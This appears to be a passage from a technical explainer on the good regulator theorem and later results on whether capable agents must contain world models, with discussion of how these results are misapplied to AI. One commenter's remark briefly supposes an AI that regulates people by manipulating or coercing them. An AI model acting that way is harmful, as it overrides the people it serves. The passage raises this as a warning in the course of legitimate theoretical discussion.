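This equivalence is about the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. Dovetail's wiki page *Behavior versus structure* illustrates the difference with x + x and 2x, which always give the same answer by different steps. Similarly, quicksort and bubblesort turn any list into the same sorted list by different procedures. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that implement it, so knowing the function isn't enough to identify the algorithm.

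Harwood came to the theorem with this difference in mind. At AI Safety Camp he worked in a team of six on the question in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which is under what conditions agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. The project was too short for the team to find and prove a theorem to answer it.

In a later discussion, Harwood explained why structure matters with the example of two AIs trained in the same environment. One learns to compute the best response to each input, and the other learns a table that lists the responses. They perform identically in training. But if there are more possible inputs than table entries, the table must lack the right answer for some input, and the two AIs will behave differently on it. If the table covers every possible input, Harwood thinks the distinction matters little.

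The good regulator theorems do not distinguish an AI that calculates a posterior from one that looks up the answer. A policy assigns an action to every observation on a fixed list, and the theorems treat two regulators with the same policy as the same regulator. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood therefore classes the original theorem, Wentworth's expected-utility version and his own as behavioural rather than structural. They imply nothing about a regulator's internal structure except that it must be compatible with the regulator's behaviour.

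## What the theorem can support in arguments about AI

Harwood criticises the way Conant and Ashby described their own theorem, but he doesn't name any argument about AI alignment that overstates its significance. Others have raised that worry, including a LessWrong moderator who selected the explainer for wider reading and was surprised that so much other work was based on such a limited theorem. The moderator suggested that people may assume the theorem's spirit is valid and that changes like Wentworth's fix it, but added that it would be sad if many had cited it because they believed the title and never checked the proof.

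### Arguments from the 1970 title

In 2021 TurnTrout, the commenter who gave the example of the garbage-filled streets, complained that people were confidently using the 1970 paper to support sweeping claims about how to organise society or make an ethical superintelligence. The paper had 1,317 citations by then, and TurnTrout suspected that these people had seen the title and the citation count and assumed that somebody else had checked the proof.

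The original theorem cannot support a claim about ethical superintelligence. It ranks regulators by the entropy of the outcome, so an AI that reliably causes a disaster ranks as high as one that reliably prevents it. It also assumes that the regulator observes the exact state of the system, which no AI could do for a whole society.

Andy E. Williams commented under Harwood's explainer that people misapply the theorem to alignment because they don't specify which system the AI regulates or what counts as a model of that system. An AI that regulates its own outputs to suit people is very different from one that regulates the people themselves and may manipulate or coerce them. Williams also warned against treating a model of human values as a fixed list of goals, since people keep revising their values.

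These warnings are reasonable, but they don't depend on the theorem. Williams concluded from it that correctly modelling whatever system you think you are regulating is "non-negotiable". The original theorem does not imply this. Its regulator receives S directly, so it has no estimate of S that could be wrong, and its best policy may ignore S altogether. Williams also quoted the theorem as requiring that a regulator "contain" a model, whereas the 1970 title uses "be". This change turns a claim about the regulator's behaviour into one about its structure.

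Another commenter applied the theorem to EU law, with the AI regulator as R and the worldwide AI industry as S. This commenter did check the conditions and saw that no public authority has perfect knowledge of the industry, but then inferred that the authority cannot minimise the entropy of the outcome. That doesn't follow, because a regulator with partial information still has a best available policy, which Harwood's 2025 theorem describes.

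### Thobani's objection to the definition of a model

Academic papers use the theorem in much the same way. Imran Thobani collected examples in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (*Synthese*, 2024). A 2020 robotics paper advising new graduate students cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. A 2013 psychology paper cites it as proof that the brain must build and use a model of its physical and social surroundings. The psychologists meant a model that lets a person imagine possible futures, which is far more than a deterministic function from S to R.

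Thobani argues that the 1970 definition of a model is too permissive to support any of this. His example, like Harwood's, is a regulator that never varies its action. A putter is fixed at 63 degrees, and the ground slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. The putter regulates perfectly without modeling anything. He also doubts that the deterministic regulator is always the simplest to build, since removing noise from a device may take more work than leaving it in.

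The robotics paper also cites the Internal Model Principle, a family of later and more rigorous results in control theory. The version that Thobani examines requires that different states of the outside system correspond to different states of the controller, which rules out the fixed putter, and that the controller's next state follow from its present one. He thinks these conditions are still too weak. The spring in a bicycle's suspension has a different length for each height of the ground, and he describes a ride over gradually leveling ground in which the spring meets both conditions. But the spring makes no predictions, and nobody can run it ahead of the bicycle to find out how the ground will change.

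According to Thobani, a genuine model must make predictions that represent something in the target system and that an agent can use to guide its actions. He leaves open whether the model must also work when cut off from its target. None of these requirements appears in the 1970 theorem, so a paper that cites the theorem to show that internal models are necessary needs other support.

### Neural networks and Wentworth's conditions

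The Gooder Regulator theorem, from *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, is a better starting point for arguments about AI. In 2021, one reader of that post worked out what the theorem might imply for a neural network in training. The reader argued that the parts of the network that make nearly optimal decisions gain influence during training. If information arrives in stages and storing it takes scarce resources, those parts should come to compress it and keep it for later. The reader concluded that networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments, and thought this could be proved, at least under plausible conditions. Wentworth called the outline basically correct and expected that the theorem could apply to most architectures in use.

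How well the conditions hold depends on what one takes the variables to be. Another commenter suggested treating the training data as X, the network's weights as M, and a new image to classify as part of the later input. The bottleneck is then real, because after training the network has only its weights to work with. The other conditions are harder to meet:

- Trained networks are at best nearly optimal.
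- Ordinary training doesn't force the weights to hold as little information as possible, and large networks can memorise individual examples.
- The tasks may not be varied enough. The first reader conceded this, and suggested that a network would store whatever had mattered to its performance so far.

The conclusion may well be true, but because the conditions are only roughly satisfied, the theorem gives a reason to expect it rather than a proof. The reader also suggested a stronger version, in which the network uses its model for something like expected utility maximisation. The theorem cannot support that part at all, because Wentworth assumed that the regulator maximises expected utility.

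### The thermostat dispute

Harwood's main example, a thermostat, caused the longest argument under his explainer. His thermostat measures random changes in the outside temperature (S) and turns on the heating or air conditioning (R) to control the room's temperature (Z). Richard Kennaway objected that an ordinary thermostat measures Z and compares it with the setting. It never senses S, so it falls outside the theorem, as does every control system that senses the variable it controls.

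Harwood replied that his diagram covers a single time step. For a feedback loop, one can join many copies of the diagram, with the room's temperature at successive times in one row and the controller's states in another. Kennaway rejected this unrolling, arguing that time is continuous for a thermostat and that differential equations are the right tool. Another reader accepted the unrolling but pointed out that the arrows must still run from each outcome to the next action, with none from S to R.

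Others defended the time steps. One argued that heat takes a while to reach the sensor, so a controller that samples often enough loses nothing. Kennaway answered with the example of a commercial device for precise temperature control which, as far as its manual shows, senses only the temperature and contains no model of its surroundings. It uses PID control, a standard rule that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The other side replied that such controllers often work well but are not in general optimal, and the theorem is about optimal ones.

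Once the loop is unrolled, Harwood's 2025 theorem can be applied to each step separately. The observation X is the latest reading, and the state S is the room's present temperature and the weather. The theorem then implies that the best action for that step is a function of the reading, which is already obvious for a thermostat. The theorem doesn't cover the whole loop, because it takes the probabilities of the states as given, and heating the room now changes the states that the thermostat will face later. Most AI agents also act repeatedly on a world that their earlier actions have changed, so the same problem applies to them.

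Harwood later gave up the claim that the theorem has practical use. When a critic of his 2025 post asked for a real system that fits the theorem, he called it a toy model and said he was sure it was useless for most practical control theory. He valued it for agent foundations. In that field, Wentworth's comparison with embedded agency turned out not to hold.

### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

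Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a result that does cover feedback loops. At each step, their agent acts, receives a sensor reading and moves to a new internal state, while the environment changes in response to the action. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one set of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

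Such a set lets the observer ascribe beliefs to the agent. For each internal state, the observer lists the environment states that occur with it in the set, and treats the list as what the agent believes possible. Suppose a thermostat's heater is on only when the room is between 18 and 21 degrees, and off only when it is between 20 and 23. The observer can say that a thermostat with its heater on believes the room to be between 18 and 21 degrees. When a reading makes the heater switch off, the ascribed belief changes to between 20 and 23 degrees. The beliefs always change consistently with the readings, because the room and the thermostat never leave the set. They also imply that the goal is being met, because every combination in the set is good.

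The theorem holds for every good regulator in this sense, as long as time runs in steps and nothing is random. It is this general because its definition of a model requires very little. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer ascribes to it a single belief that never changes, however complicated the room is. If a detective eliminates suspects one by one, the observer ascribes beliefs that change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin by building a model. They treat the model as belonging to the observer as much as to the agent. The claim that a capable AI "has a model" of its environment can therefore be true in this sense without showing whether the AI plans or predicts.

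### How much information good regulation needs

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a theorem in 2004 that puts a number on the connection between regulator and system. An explainer of it appeared on LessWrong in December 2025. Here S is the state of the environment before the regulator acts and Z its state afterwards, and the regulator's achievement is the reduction in entropy from S to Z. A blind policy chooses its action without any information about S. The theorem is

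H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S;R)

B is the largest reduction that any blind policy could achieve in that environment, whatever the probabilities of the starting states. I(S;R) is the mutual information between state and action, the number of bits by which seeing the action reduces uncertainty about the state.

The explainer illustrates this with a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. A player who sees none of the digits can lower the entropy slightly by always entering 11111, since a match makes 00000 a little more common. A player who sees some of the digits can copy those and guess the rest.

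In this game B is 1 bit. Always entering 11111 merges that string with 00000, which removes 1 bit if the computer picks only between those two, and no blind policy can remove more. The last column of the table is the reduction minus B, which is the minimum mutual information that the theorem guarantees.

| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Output entropy | Reduction from 5 bits | Guaranteed information |
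|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Someone who saw only the results could work out that the last player had at least four bits of information about the computer's string, although the player had five. If a player sees three digits or fewer, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have any information about the string, even though they are using what they see.

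For arguments about AI, this has two advantages over the original theorem. It doesn't require the regulator to be optimal, and it rules out a constant regulator, which can never exceed B because its action has no mutual information with the state. But the explainer treats mutual information as probably necessary for a world model, not sufficient. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each has five bits of mutual information and never gets a match. Noise-cancelling headphones, unlike earplugs, carry information about the incoming sound, but they may only be inverting the wave as it arrives.

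### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The term "world model" is loose. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers have used it for models that predict how an environment changes, for video generators and for learned simulators, among other things. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) defined it precisely as an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They proved that one can recover such an estimate from the behaviour of any sufficiently capable and general agent.

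Their environment has finitely many states, the agent can reach every state from any other, and the probabilities don't change over time. The agent observes the state fully, chooses without randomness, and accepts goals that are either a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

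The proof works by giving the agent choices that amount to bets on its environment. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.8. The robot succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most seven times in ten pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens at least eight times. Eight or more openings are likelier (0.68), so a good agent presses blue. If red instead requires at most eight openings and blue at least nine, red is likelier to succeed (0.62), so the agent presses red. The switch implies that the median number of openings is eight, so the probability of the door opening on each push is about 0.8.

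If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101. Rare events are harder to recover. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the assumed competence, and the average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

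The variety of goals plays the same role here as the variety of tasks in the Gooder Regulator theorem. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities, even if it is optimal. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

This is much closer to what people want from the 1970 title, because the recovered model can predict what would happen under actions the agent never took. But the result is still about behaviour, since a lookup table that made the same choices would yield the same model. The proof therefore doesn't show that an AI consults a model when it decides what to do.

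The assumptions of full observation and no randomness are also strong. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both and showed that a smaller range of goals is enough. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below one half. In the door example, a robot that picks a button by tossing a coin succeeds half of the time, whatever p is, because exactly one of the two results must occur. That is always at least half of the best possible chance, so a δ of one half would allow it, even though the robot's choices reveal nothing about the door. When δ is below one half, the robot has to favour the likelier result whenever the odds are lopsided enough, so which button it favours again depends on p.
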